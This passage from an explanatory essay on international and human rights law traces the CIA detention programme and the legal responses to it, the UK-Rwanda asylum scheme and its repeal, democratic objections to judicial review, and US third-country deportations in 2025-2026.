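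The reply also objected that the Committee had interviewed none of the people involved. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impossible and that her staff had instead used 6.3 million pages of records, including earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes Republican members who thought the study biased.

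The study is strong evidence against the CIA's specific claims, though it cannot prove that pain never made anyone reveal something useful. The CIA's position that nobody can know whether the techniques produced information it could not get otherwise is awkward for its lawyers, because Bradbury had relied on its assurance that they did. If that position is correct, the CIA should not have given him the assurance.

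### How Congress and the courts responded

Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnamese interrogators had tortured, led the effort to change the law. The *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in the government's custody or physical control, "regardless of nationality or physical location". The U.S. Congress thus limited how its own government could treat members and non-members alike. Under the U.S. Code (2017), only a later statute that specifically changes the ban can override it.

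After the Act, Bradbury could no longer argue that the ban on cruel treatment did not apply abroad, but he could still argue that the CIA's techniques did not violate it, because the Act defined cruel treatment by reference to the same constitutional amendments. Philip Zelikow, a senior State Department adviser, argued in *The McCain Amendment and U.S. Obligations under Article 16* (2006) that the ban now applied to the CIA's interrogations abroad. Bradbury still approved six techniques in July 2007, including prolonged sleep deprivation, reasoning that they did not shock the conscience. The Act restricted interrogators to the Army's manual only for detainees in the Defense Department's custody or facilities (Suleman 2020). The CIA last used its techniques in November 2007.

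The same Act had also taken away Guantánamo prisoners' right to habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge makes the government justify a detention. Congress tried again to remove it in 2006. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Lakhdar Boumediene and five other Algerians had been living in Bosnia when Bosnian police handed them to American forces in January 2002. The government argued that foreigners outside sovereign American territory had no constitutional rights, and that Guantánamo was legally Cuban.

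Justice Anthony Kennedy looked instead at who controlled the base. Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) quotes his reply that the Constitution grants the power to govern territory but not the power "to decide when and where its terms apply". He considered the prisoners' citizenship and status, the fairness of the process that had classified them, the nature of the place, and the practical obstacles to a hearing. That November a trial judge found too little evidence against Boumediene and four of the others and ordered their release.

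*Boumediene* still left the government some room to avoid habeas corpus review by choosing where to hold prisoners. In 2010 an appeals court refused habeas corpus to foreigners whom American forces had brought to Bagram air base in Afghanistan, largely because the base was in a war zone. A prisoner whose family and lawyers do not know where he is will also struggle to bring a case anywhere.

The Obama administration revised the government's reading of the Convention against Torture in November 2014. ACLU's *U.N. Presses U.S. on Torture Policies* reports that the administration said the Convention applied to places abroad that the United States "controls as a governmental authority", including Guantánamo and American-registered ships and aircraft. According to the UN Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014), the US delegation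 also said that the Senate's reservation set no geographical limit, which contradicted Bradbury's fallback argument.

The new position kept part of his main argument, because "governmental authority" is close to his own test. The treaty might still not cover a secret prison on another government's land, and Human Rights Watch (2014) criticised the new position as too narrow. The 2005 Act covers such a prison, but it is an American law that Congress could change.

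President Obama limited all interrogators to the techniques in the Army manual by an executive order in January 2009. In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, Feinstein warned that a later president could reverse this "with the stroke of a pen". She and McCain turned the limit into law in 2015. The statute covers prisoners in armed conflict but exempts ordinary law enforcement agencies. It requires the Army's techniques to avoid force and threats of force, and it requires the government to notify the Red Cross of these prisoners and give it prompt access to them. It addresses both gaps the lawyers had used, because it applies wherever the government has control and specifies what interrogators may do.

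In 2026 the American position rests on the torture statute, the 2005 ban and the 2015 limit. The executive order's ban on long-term CIA prisons is less secure because Congress has never put it into law.

### The states that helped

European countries that had helped the CIA were easier to sue. On 31 December 2003 Macedonian border officers detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whose name resembled a terrorism suspect's. They held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days, then handed him over at the airport to a CIA team that beat, sodomised and drugged him. The CIA flew him to Afghanistan and held him there for four months before releasing him on a road in Albania. An American court dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it might expose state secrets.

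In *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found Macedonia responsible for the torture of El-Masri at a Macedonian airport. Americans had inflicted the torture, but Macedonia was responsible because its officials had helped and had done nothing to stop it. Following the reasoning in *Soering*, the Court also held Macedonia responsible for his imprisonment in Afghanistan, because its officials had handed him over despite the obvious risk. The Court awarded him €60,000.

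Poland let the CIA run a prison at a military base in Stare Kiejkuty. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi suspected of planning the bombing of the American warship USS *Cole*, spent about six months there from December 2002. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland knew what the CIA was using the prison for and should have known that prisoners there faced torture. Poland was responsible even if it did not know exactly what happened in the cells. The Court ordered Poland to seek an assurance that the United States would not execute al-Nashiri. Romania and Lithuania lost similar cases in 2018.

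Jurisdiction was easy to establish because the victims had been on European soil. The survivors in *S.S. and Others* had been on the high seas, so the European Court of Human Rights never examined Italy's help to Libya in the same way.

### The duty to prosecute

States have a duty to act on torture even if they had no part in it. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice considered the case of Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then lived in Senegal. His victims accused his regime of large-scale torture. Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him, but Senegal neither did so nor put him on trial.

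The judges held that a state must investigate as soon as it has reason to suspect that a torturer is on its territory. It must then submit his case to its prosecutors, whether or not another state has asked for him, unless it chooses to extradite him. Lack of money did not excuse Senegal. The judges also held that every party to the Convention has an interest in the others complying with it, so Belgium could sue even if none of the victims had been Belgian at the time. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison.

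The ruling does not require prosecutors to bring charges if the evidence is too weak. Belgium also could not bring a similar case against the United States under the Convention, because the United States opted out of the court's jurisdiction when it ratified. American interrogators do run a risk if they travel abroad, since any other party must investigate a suspected torturer it finds on its territory.

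### The emergency argument

People who argue for allowing torture usually describe a captured terrorist who won't reveal the location of a bomb that will kill hundreds of people within the hour. If pain would make him talk, refusing to inflict it seems to put a guilty man's comfort above innocent lives. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed in 2002 that judges issue torture warrants, arguing that officials would torture in such a case anyway and should do so openly.

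Interrogators never know everything that the ticking-bomb example assumes: that they have the right man, that the bomb exists, that torture will make him tell the truth in time, and that no other method would work. The CIA's own rules allowed waterboarding only where the agency had credible intelligence of an imminent attack. Feinstein reports that her committee found no case in which the techniques produced intelligence on an imminent threat, and that prisoners regularly made things up.

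German police came closer to the imagined case in October 2002. They had arrested Magnus Gäfgen for kidnapping an eleven-year-old boy, and Wolfgang Daschner, a senior officer in Frankfurt, ordered a subordinate to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. Gäfgen was the kidnapper and quickly revealed where the boy was, but the threat could not have saved the boy because Gäfgen had already killed him. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that even saving a child's life could not justify it.

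Torture should be banned without exception because of what a government must do to have it available. This is a better reason than uncertainty alone, since police are allowed to shoot an apparent gunman who turns out to be unarmed. To have torture available, a government has to train people, find doctors and lawyers willing to help, and give frightened officials a rule for deciding when a case is exceptional. The CIA began with one supposedly exceptional prisoner, but its interrogators went on to use the techniques on at least 39, including 17 without approval from headquarters. They worked in secret on foreigners who had no vote, so there was little to stop the exception from spreading.

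Defenders of the ban should still admit that somebody may one day die whom torture would have saved. Israel's Supreme Court tried to allow for that case in 1999. It held that interrogators had no authority to use force, but that one who had used it could plead necessity at his trial. European law leaves less room for leniency. A German court convicted Daschner and the subordinate but imposed only suspended fines, which the European Court considered almost token.

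### Who paid, and who refused

No court has convicted a CIA officer for what happened in the secret prisons. The Justice Department announced in 2009 that it would not prosecute anyone who had followed its legal advice in good faith, so Bybee's opinions protected interrogators long after Goldsmith had withdrawn the main one. A special prosecutor, John Durham, examined the treatment of 101 prisoners and closed the last two cases, including the one on Gul Rahman's death, without charges in 2012. CIA headquarters had decided not to discipline an officer involved in that death, because headquarters itself had been "motivated to extract any and all operational information" from Rahman.

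The lawyers also escaped punishment. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that Bybee and John Yoo, who had drafted much of the 2002 memorandum, had committed misconduct, but a senior official downgraded the finding to poor judgment. Bybee was by then a federal judge. The psychologists, whose company received $81 million from the CIA, settled a lawsuit in 2017 with two former prisoners and Rahman's family.

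Courts convicted a few people for acts outside the programme. An American court imprisoned a CIA contractor, David Passaro, for beating an Afghan prisoner who later died. Italian courts convicted more than twenty Americans in their absence for abducting a cleric in Milan. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, went to prison for revealing a colleague's identity.

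Many officials had objected at the time. The FBI, whose agents had questioned Abu Zubaydah without force, refused to take part in coercive interrogations. In January 2003 the CIA's chief of interrogations told colleagues he wanted nothing more to do with the programme and would retire. According to Feinstein, interrogators and managers at the prisons sometimes asked to stop, and headquarters overruled them. Supervisors told some officers not to put their concerns in writing. Those who refused kept themselves out of the abuse but rarely spared a prisoner, because the CIA could find somebody else to continue.

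Objectors achieved more when the government needed their approval or feared a written record. Alberto Mora, the Navy's chief lawyer, opposed harsh methods that the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had authorised for Guantánamo. In January 2003 Mora threatened to sign a memorandum against the authorisation, and Rumsfeld withdrew it the same day. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, criticised the programme and recommended that the CIA seek new legal advice. The CIA suspended the techniques while it did so. Both successes were partial, because the Defense Department obtained a new opinion supporting harsh methods, which Document Afterlives summarises, and Bradbury's memoranda let the CIA carry on.

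Zelikow later testified that the White House had tried to collect and destroy every copy of his memorandum. A copy survived, and the State Department released it in 2012.

Newspapers and foreign governments did more to end the programme. The CIA had to leave nearly every country where it had opened a prison, because the press exposed the site or the host government asked it to go. By March 2006 only one country still hosted a CIA prison.

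## A parliament overrides its courts: the UK and Rwanda

In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not lawfully send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Parliament then passed an Act requiring officials and judges to treat Rwanda as a safe country. Whereas the CIA's lawyers argued around legal limits in secret memoranda, the British government tried to remove one openly, and an elected legislature overruled five unelected judges after a public debate. The case is therefore a good test of the democratic objection to human rights law, which holds that voters and their representatives should decide what a country does, without courts or treaties stopping them.

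### The 2022 agreement

Britain and Rwanda announced their agreement on 14 April 2022. It covered people who had reached Britain irregularly, mostly in small boats across the Channel, after passing through a safe country such as France without claiming asylum there. Britain would fly these people to Rwanda without considering their claims, and Rwandan officials would decide whether they were refugees. Those who succeeded would receive asylum in Rwanda, not in Britain. The British government hoped this would deter people from crossing and ruin the smugglers' business.

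Rwanda promised to treat the new arrivals as the Refugee Convention requires and not to return refugees to danger. Lawyers call such a promise a diplomatic assurance. The memorandum containing it was not binding in international law, gave individuals no rights and could not be enforced in court. Britain paid Rwanda £140 million that month, most of it into a development fund, and agreed to resettle some of the most vulnerable refugees living in Rwanda.

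The first flight was due to leave on 14 June 2022. The European Court of Human Rights asked Britain not to remove one passenger, an Iraqi, until British courts had finished examining the policy. Other passengers obtained orders that evening, and the plane did not take off.

### What the judges knew about Rwanda

The High Court upheld the policy in December 2022, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it by two votes to one in June 2023. The UK Supreme Court decided the case unanimously in *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023). It applied the *Soering* test to chain refoulement, asking whether there was a real risk that Rwanda would reject genuine refugees and send them back to the countries they had fled.

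The High Court had thought the Home Secretary was entitled to rely on Rwanda's assurances. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess the risk for themselves, by looking at how the asylum system worked in practice and whether Rwanda had kept similar promises before. They also had to give particular weight to the views of UNHCR, which had worked in Rwanda for decades.

Rwanda had taken in many people from Congo and Burundi without examining their cases individually. It had little experience of deciding individual claims, and reported only 152 decisions between 2019 and June 2022. An immigration department inside the intelligence service interviewed each applicant. The department had no legal power to reject anyone, yet it had turned away at least 8 per cent of the applicants UNHCR knew about. A part-time committee of senior officials decided the remaining cases and often gave no real reasons.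 Applicants had been able to appeal to a court since 2018, but none had done so.

Between 2020 and 2022 this committee rejected every Afghan, Syrian and Yemeni claim that UNHCR knew of. In the same period Britain granted asylum in 74 per cent of Afghan cases, 98 per cent of Syrian and 40 per cent of Yemeni. The Rwandan figures must rest on few decisions, because most applicants came from elsewhere in Africa. But UNHCR explained the rejections by saying that Rwandan officials thought people from the Middle East and Afghanistan should seek asylum in their own region.

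UNHCR also reported that Rwanda had expelled six people who asked for asylum at Kigali airport. One was a Syrian whom Rwanda put on a flight towards Syria on 19 April 2022, six days after it signed the memorandum with Britain. The judges accepted that passengers on a planned British flight would not be treated the same way at the airport. They were more troubled by Rwanda's defence that it could expel people who used forged papers or did not ask for asylum at once. Refugees often do both, so the defence suggested that Rwanda had misunderstood the Convention it was promising to apply.

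The most damaging evidence concerned an earlier agreement, under which Israel sent Eritreans and Sudanese to Rwanda from 2013 to 2018. Rwanda had promised not to return them to danger, but UNHCR found that Rwanda routinely moved them in secret to Uganda, and it gave evidence on more than a hundred such people. The Foreign Office warned British ministers about this in April 2021. Ministers do not seem to have investigated why the agreement failed, and the Home Secretary told the court that the agreement was irrelevant.

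The UK government reasonably answered some of this by saying that past failures were a poor guide, because Rwanda now had money and its reputation at stake and a committee would monitor it. The UK Supreme Court accepted that Rwanda had made its promises in good faith, but doubted that it could change its officials' habits quickly. Monitoring would come too late for the first people Rwanda sent back. It would also depend on lawyers and others who risked punishment for criticising the Rwandan government. In 2018 Rwandan police shot dead at least twelve refugees who were protesting about cuts to their food rations.

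The judgment is narrower than its political effect might suggest. The judges did not rule out sending asylum seekers to another country for a decision, and they allowed that Rwanda might become safe. Goodwin-Gill, in *Introductory Note to R (AAA (Syria) and Others)*, notes that they left several other arguments aside, including whether the plan unlawfully penalised refugees for entering the UK illegally.

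### The treaty and the Act

The government responded in two ways. First, on 5 December 2023, it signed a binding treaty with Rwanda to replace the memorandum. Rwanda agreed not to send anyone it received from Britain anywhere except back to Britain. It also agreed to improve its asylum procedure and accept independent monitoring. These promises were aimed directly at the risk the judges had identified. Rwanda passed three new asylum laws the following April. According to Goodwin-Gill, UNHCR accepted that the treaty would fix some of the defects, but thought it would need a long effort and a change of attitude among officials.

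The government could have relied on the treaty and asked the courts to reconsider whether Rwanda was safe. Instead, two days after signing it, the government introduced a bill to prevent them from doing so. The Home Secretary, James Cleverly, had to state on the bill's front page that he could not say it was compatible with the European Convention.

The UK Parliament's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* became law on 25 April 2024. Every decision-maker, including a judge, had to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. No court could consider a claim that Rwanda would unlawfully send people on to other countries, decide their cases unfairly or break the treaty. The Act set aside most of the Human Rights Act 1998, through which British courts apply the Convention. If the European Court asked Britain to halt a removal, as it had in 2022, only a minister could decide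 whether to comply, and judges had to ignore the request.

The Act left one exception, for a person with "compelling evidence" that Rwanda was unsafe for him in particular. A gay Iranian, for example, could have argued that he would face violence in Kigali, but not that Rwanda would send him back to Iran. The exception did not cover onward removal, the risk on which the government had lost its case.

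The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, tried to let decision-makers consider evidence that Rwanda was unsafe. A version of the bill published by the UK Parliament would have required them to treat Rwanda as safe "unless presented with credible evidence to the contrary". The Lords also wanted to delay the declaration of safety until Rwanda had put the promised safeguards in place. The elected House of Commons rejected all their amendments.

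Ministers could cite an earlier statute of this kind. A 2004 Act had required officials and courts to assume that Greece, among other European countries, would not send refugees on to danger. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, found too little evidence to reject that assumption. Two years later, in a case about an Afghan whom Belgium had sent to Greece, the European Court found that the Greek asylum system had broken down and that Belgium had breached Article 3. The 2004 Act shows how such statutes go wrong, since Parliament's view of Greece remained law while conditions there changed.

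### What Parliament could change

British courts must apply an Act of Parliament even if it breaches a treaty. The Supreme Court had based its ruling on the Human Rights Act and other statutes, which Parliament was free to amend. The Rwanda Act therefore had its intended effect within Britain. Parliament left the courts their power to declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, but such a declaration would have embarrassed the government without stopping flights to Rwanda.

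Parliament could not release Britain from its treaties by passing the Act. The Act states that "the validity of an Act is unaffected by international law", which is true in a British court, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. An asylum seeker removed under the Act could still have complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges would have examined the evidence about Rwanda that British judges had to ignore.

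A government that wants to end the duty has to leave the treaty. Britain can leave the European Convention by giving six months' notice. It would remain responsible for what it did before leaving, and it would have to deal with the effects on Northern Ireland's peace settlement, which relies on the Convention. Customary law and the other treaties that ban return would still bind it. The Act kept Britain in all these treaties and declared that removals to Rwanda complied with them.

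Parliament also could not control what would happen in Rwanda. It could influence events there by paying for training or negotiating better terms, as the treaty did, but a vote in London could not ensure that an officer in Kigali would not put a Syrian on a plane to Damascus. The Act made this worse by requiring officials to treat Rwanda "conclusively" as safe, with no end date. If soldiers had seized power in Rwanda and torn up the treaty, British officials would still have had to treat the country as safe until Parliament changed the law.

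### Cost and cancellation

The government was still preparing flights when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an election for 4 July 2024. Labour won, and on 6 July the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, confirmed that nobody would be sent to Rwanda. The Home Office (2024) reported that "only four volunteers and no asylum seekers" had gone there in more than two years.

The Home Office put total spending to June 2024 at £715 million, including £290 million for Rwanda and £95 million for detention and reception centres. Computer systems cost £134 million, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Undocumented Migrants* (Eagle, 2025). These figures overstate the cost of the Rwanda plan because they include spending on a related law, the Illegal Migration Act 2023, according to the Migration Observatory's *The uncertain financial implications of the UK's Rwanda policy*. If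 the flights had begun, Britain would have owed up to £150,874 per person over five years for processing and living costs, plus further payments into the development fund.

No one knows whether the plan would have deterred anyone, because Britain never forcibly flew anyone to Rwanda. Its supporters can fairly say that it was never tested, but they cannot claim that it worked.

The Act remained law for more than a year after the policy ended. Asylum Aid, a charity, had challenged it in court. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the case ended in January 2025 with an agreed order and a government commitment to repeal the Act. The repealing statute became law on 2 December 2025 (Immigration Advice Authority, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act receives Royal Assent*, 2025). According to EIN, the new statute also repealed most of the Illegal Migration Act.

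In November 2024 Britain asked Rwanda to forgo the two remaining payments of £50 million each, and Rwanda replied that this was acceptable, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026). Rwanda withdrew its agreement in February 2025, on the day Britain announced measures against it over the war in eastern Congo. It then claimed the £100 million, and a further £6 million because Britain had resettled none of Rwanda's vulnerable refugees. By then Rwanda had agreed to take people deported from the United States. The arbitrators rejected every claim in May 2026, one of them only by a majority. They found that neither government had pursued resettlement until the two fell out.

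### The objection from equal votes

Elected politicians made the Rwanda plan and other elected politicians ended it. A critic of judicial power could say this is how things should work. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, gives the best-known argument for that view in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006).

Waldron starts from the fact that people who take rights seriously still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require. A society needs a common answer, and whoever loses can ask why the other view prevailed. If Parliament decided, they can be told that everyone had an equal vote in choosing its members, who then voted as equals. If a court struck the law down, the explanation is that a majority of the judges voted that way and no one else had a vote. Waldron thinks this insults citizens by not treating them as equals, and that courts are no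 more likely than legislatures to reach the right answer.

He limits his argument to societies with a working democracy, universal adult suffrage, decent courts and a general commitment to individual and minority rights. He objects only to courts having the power to override legislation, as the US Supreme Court does, and not to their power to check whether officials have obeyed the law. His argument therefore does not cover the 2023 judgment, in which the British judges reviewed a minister's decision under statutes that Parliament had passed.

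Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist, objects to rights courts for a related reason. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), he argues that people are dominated when they live under a power they cannot control, even if those who hold it mean well. Citizens cannot vote judges out, but parties have to build a majority from many minorities, so they have a reason to listen to people they might otherwise ignore.

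Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, is more concerned with how judges have used the European Convention. In his 2019 Reith Lectures, published as *Trials of the State*, he accused the European Court of turning a short list of basic protections into a power to make law on matters that voters should decide. His main example was the right to private and family life. But he accepted that some rights are fundamental, including the right not to be arbitrarily detained, injured or killed.

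In *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), the Oxford political philosopher David Miller argues that a self-governing people must be able to decide who joins it, because newcomers will affect its culture, its spending and eventually its votes. He also thinks that a state owes outsiders reasons when it turns them away, and that it owes refugees protection, though not necessarily in the country they choose. On his view, Britain could send a refugee to another country that would actually protect him.

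### Those who bear the cost have no vote

Waldron's answer to the loser, that his vote counted equally, works only if the loser had a vote. That answer fails for a Syrian in a British detention centre who asks why Parliament's view of Rwanda should prevail over his. He had no vote, although he might end up in a Syrian prison if Parliament was wrong, and the citizens who could vote ran no such risk.

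Waldron himself distinguishes the people whose rights are at stake in a decision from those who take part in making it. He worries most when a majority decides in its own favour against a minority whose rights are at stake. Immigration law goes further, because the affected minority has no vote.

Even if the Syrian's lack of a vote weakens Parliament's claim to decide, five judges do not necessarily have a better claim, because they do not represent Syrians either. British voters also disagreed with one another about what they owed to refugees, and many voted with refugees in mind.

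That reply is right about voting, but a court offers a hearing. The asylum seekers in the 2023 case were parties to it, with lawyers. They produced evidence about Rwanda, heard the government's answer and received a reasoned judgment. In Parliament they depended entirely on other people choosing to speak for them. A hearing is a poor substitute for a vote in deciding what a whole society should do, but it is more useful than a vote to someone who wants to show that officials are about to make a mistake about him.

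The Act also fits Waldron's argument badly because the dispute was mainly about a question of fact, and equal votes give a majority no special authority over facts. The government accepted that it must not send refugees back to persecution, even indirectly, but disagreed with the judges about whether Rwanda would do so. Sumption, a critic of the Strasbourg court, told the BBC in November 2023 that passing a law to change the facts was "profoundly discreditable".

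His position is consistent. He has argued that Britain should leave the Convention, and a majority could make that choice openly and take responsibility for it. Waldron's argument would support the majority's right to do so, at least for British citizens. Waldron also defends an absolute ban on torture, so he is committed to rights even though he disputes that judges should decide about them.

Bellamy's idea of domination supports the Syrian even more strongly. An asylum seeker whom a minister can detain and put on a plane has less control over the power he lives under than almost anyone. Parties competing for votes have no reason to listen to him unless enough voters care. In a 2014 article, Bellamy accepted the European Convention on the condition that democratic states jointly control it and that its court leaves them room to respond. Governments can use that control to put pressure on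 the judges, as the Council of Europe's members did over migration in their Chișinău Declaration of 2026.

Miller's argument supports the plan's aim much better than it supports the Act. If a people may decide who joins it, Britain may refuse to settle those who cross the Channel and look for another country to take them. But the right to decide who joins does not include a right to choose where else a person ends up, which is all that non-refoulement restricts. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them. Miller replied that refusing entry only closes one option among many. Even if that reply holds at the border, it does not cover putting someone on a flight to Kigali under guard.

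The political process did end the plan, and defenders of that process can take some credit, but not too much. Labour had attacked the scheme largely as an expensive gimmick, a complaint on behalf of taxpayers. Voters had the chance to end it before anyone was harmed only because court orders had kept the planes on the ground for two years.

### Courts as guardians of people without votes

The American lawyer John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges can strengthen democracy. He thought they should overrule legislators when the political process cannot be trusted, but not simply because the judges have different values. In his view, the process cannot be trusted when those in power are blocking change or when a majority is ignoring the interests of a group it does not identify with. He regarded resident foreigners as a fairly easy case for special protection, since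 they cannot vote and few legislators have ever been in their position.

Ely's remedy is to tie the interests of people without power to those of people who have it. A 2004 British ruling against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects shows how this can work. The judges objected partly because the law did not apply to British suspects. Parliament replaced it with milder restrictions that also applied to citizens, accepting a weaker measure once voters might face it themselves.

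The method works less well in immigration law, because a state does not deport its own citizens and a court can't simply order equal treatment. Extradition still offers a comparison. In 2017 English judges refused to extradite several men accused of taking part in the Rwandan genocide, after hearing evidence about the independence of Rwanda's courts. Under the 2024 Act, a Syrian asylum seeker accused of no crime could not have asked a judge to consider whether Rwanda would treat his claim fairly.

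Ely's theory justifies close scrutiny, in which a court makes the government produce its evidence and explain why it is treating outsiders worse. The theory does not identify any treatment as always wrong. If the government had convinced a court that Rwanda was now safe, a judge following Ely would have allowed the flights.

### Treaties as promises a democracy makes

A different reply starts from the fact that elected governments accepted these limits. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that, in the negotiations over the European Convention, the strongest supporters of an enforceable treaty were new or recently restored democracies such as Italy and West Germany. They wanted to bind any future government that might slide back into dictatorship. Britain, an older democracy, resisted a compulsory court. It ratified the Convention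 in 1951 but did not let individuals complain to Strasbourg until 1966.

On this account, a treaty limits a majority the way a constitution does. Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Moravcsik extended the idea in 2009, arguing that international institutions can improve a democracy by protecting minorities and forcing governments to justify themselves. Voters who dislike a particular judgment still live under a commitment that their representatives made and have chosen to keep.

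Critics in Sumption's camp can answer that nobody in 1950 promised what the judges later enforced, but Parliament knew what the commitment included when it passed the Human Rights Act in 1998. Britain had ratified the Convention against Torture, which explicitly bans return to torture, in 1988. The European Court added its own ban on removal in *Soering* in 1989 and decided *Chahal* in 1996. The Act then told British judges to take the Court's decisions into account.

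Self-binding explains why Britain may not break the rule while it remains a party, so it supports a veto that the country can end by giving notice. It does not explain why a people should bind itself for the benefit of foreigners. Italy and West Germany were mainly protecting their own citizens from their own future governments. The Syrian benefits from the promise because its drafters wrote "everyone within their jurisdiction", and he has no say if Britain decides to withdraw it.

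### Trustees and fiduciaries

Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, offers a reason that does not depend on consent. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) he compares states to families in a crowded block of flats, who cannot use their property without affecting the people next door. He argues that because states divide the world among themselves, each holds its share partly on behalf of everyone. In his view, a government should take account of the foreigners its decisions affect, give them a chance to be heard and explain what it decides.

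Benvenisti lets a state put its own citizens first, and requires it to give way only when it can spare foreigners harm with little or no loss to itself. His theory therefore applies to more decisions than the others do, but restricts them least. It would cover a British decision about fishing or interest rates but would rarely forbid one. On this view, Parliament was wrong to stop decision-makers from looking at evidence about Rwanda, since doing so would have been little burden. But if a government had listened and apologised, the theory alone could not stop it from sending people to Rwanda.

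The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent develop a stricter version in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a guardian managing a child's inheritance, holds power over another person's affairs and must not use it for his own ends. Criddle and Fox-Decent think a state's authority over people has the same structure. Nobody could sensibly entrust a state with the power to torture or enslave them, so no state has that authority, whatever its voters want. They use this argument to explain peremptory norms, and it rules out a small number of acts entirely.

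They extend the argument to foreigners at the border. A state that claims the right to turn someone away exercises power over him, so it must be able to justify its decision to him as well as to its citizens. It may refuse him for good reasons, but it cannot claim authority to send him somewhere he would be persecuted.

The obvious objection is that the Syrian never entrusted Britain with anything, and that British ministers already have beneficiaries, the voters who elected them, whose interests may conflict with the Syrian's. Criddle and Fox-Decent can reply that the state owes outsiders fair treatment but does not have to advance their interests as it does those of its own people. That is sensible, but the theory then needs a prior account of what fairness requires. The idea of a fiduciary gives little reason to reconsider to someone who thinks it fair to weigh a small risk of torture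 against public safety, as Britain argued in *Chahal*.

### Besson and the need for authority

Samantha Besson, a Swiss legal philosopher, argues in a 2012 article on the extraterritorial reach of the European Convention that a state owes human rights duties only to people over whom it exercises political and legal authority. The power to affect their lives is not enough. The state must have effective control and must also govern them in some sense, by making rules for them and claiming that they ought to obey.

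Besson's reason is connected with democracy. She argues that human rights protect people's standing as equals within a political order, so they apply only where the person has a place in such an order. They also need an institution that can carry out the duties that go with them, because a right to a fair hearing means little against a state that runs no courts for the person claiming it. In her view, states may still owe other people moral duties, or duties under other bodies of law, but these are not human rights duties.

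The asylum seekers in the Rwanda case easily meet Besson's test. Britain had received their claims, applied its law to them and in many cases detained them. They were subject to British authority without having a vote, so in her view their rights are part of what makes that authority acceptable. Because they were subject to that authority, a court also has good reason to hear them and to veto their removal if the evidence is strong enough.

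People further away do not meet Besson's requirement of political authority. A state that bombs a city it does not govern has power over the people it kills, but not political authority, so Besson's view would leave Ksenija Banković's family in Belgrade without a human rights claim. It would also exclude the passengers whom a Libyan crew took back in a boat that Italy had paid for. If Britain had persuaded France to send the same Syrian to Rwanda before he reached the Channel, he would have had to bring his complaint against France.

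## Deporting people to third countries: the United States, 2025–2026

Since its policy began in 2025, the United States has deported thousands of people to countries where they are not citizens and may never have been. Human rights groups count more than 25,000 such deportations to 29 countries, the vast majority to Mexico, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Britain planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda but never forcibly sent anyone. The people in the main American lawsuit, however, already have final removal orders, so the dispute is over where the government may send them and whether it must first let them say what they fear there.

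### Two protections in American law

American law implements the Refugee Convention's ban on return through withholding of removal. If a person shows that he would more likely than not face a threat to his life or freedom in a country, on one of the grounds the Convention lists, officials have no discretion to deport him there. People convicted of particularly serious crimes cannot claim this protection.

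The second protection comes from the Convention against Torture. American courts could not enforce that treaty without a statute, so Congress passed the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998. The Act made the treaty's ban on return American policy, "regardless of whether the person is physically present in the United States". Congress chose those words five years after the Supreme Court, in *Sale*, refused to apply the refugee rule on the high seas.

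The Act left the details to regulations. These do not disqualify anyone for a criminal record, but the person must still show that torture is more likely than not. That standard is harder to meet than the European "real risk" test. An American judge could approve the deportation of a man with a 40 per cent chance of being tortured, which the Strasbourg court would almost certainly forbid.

Congress also ranked the possible destinations, as Murphy (2026) explains in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the main ruling on the policy. The government must first try the country the person chooses, then his country of citizenship, then places to which he has a weaker link, such as an earlier home. It may turn to any other willing country only if these fail.

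### Protection against one country

Both protections apply to a named country. If a judge grants withholding to a man from Mali, the United States may not send him there, but the ruling does not cover Ghana. On 18 February 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, issued a directive to its officers about people with these protections. According to CLINIC's *Updates on Third Country Removals and the D.V.D. Litigation* (2025), the directive described the protections as "country-specific" and instructed officers to consider deporting these people to another country when they came in for routine check-ins.

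The gap does not in itself breach international law. If Ghana is safe and will let the man stay, the United States can send him there without breaking either treaty. But no judge has considered Ghana. Immigration judges rule only on countries where the government has proposed to send someone, so he cannot raise his fear of Ghana at his hearing. If the government picks Ghana after the hearing, he may get no chance to raise it.

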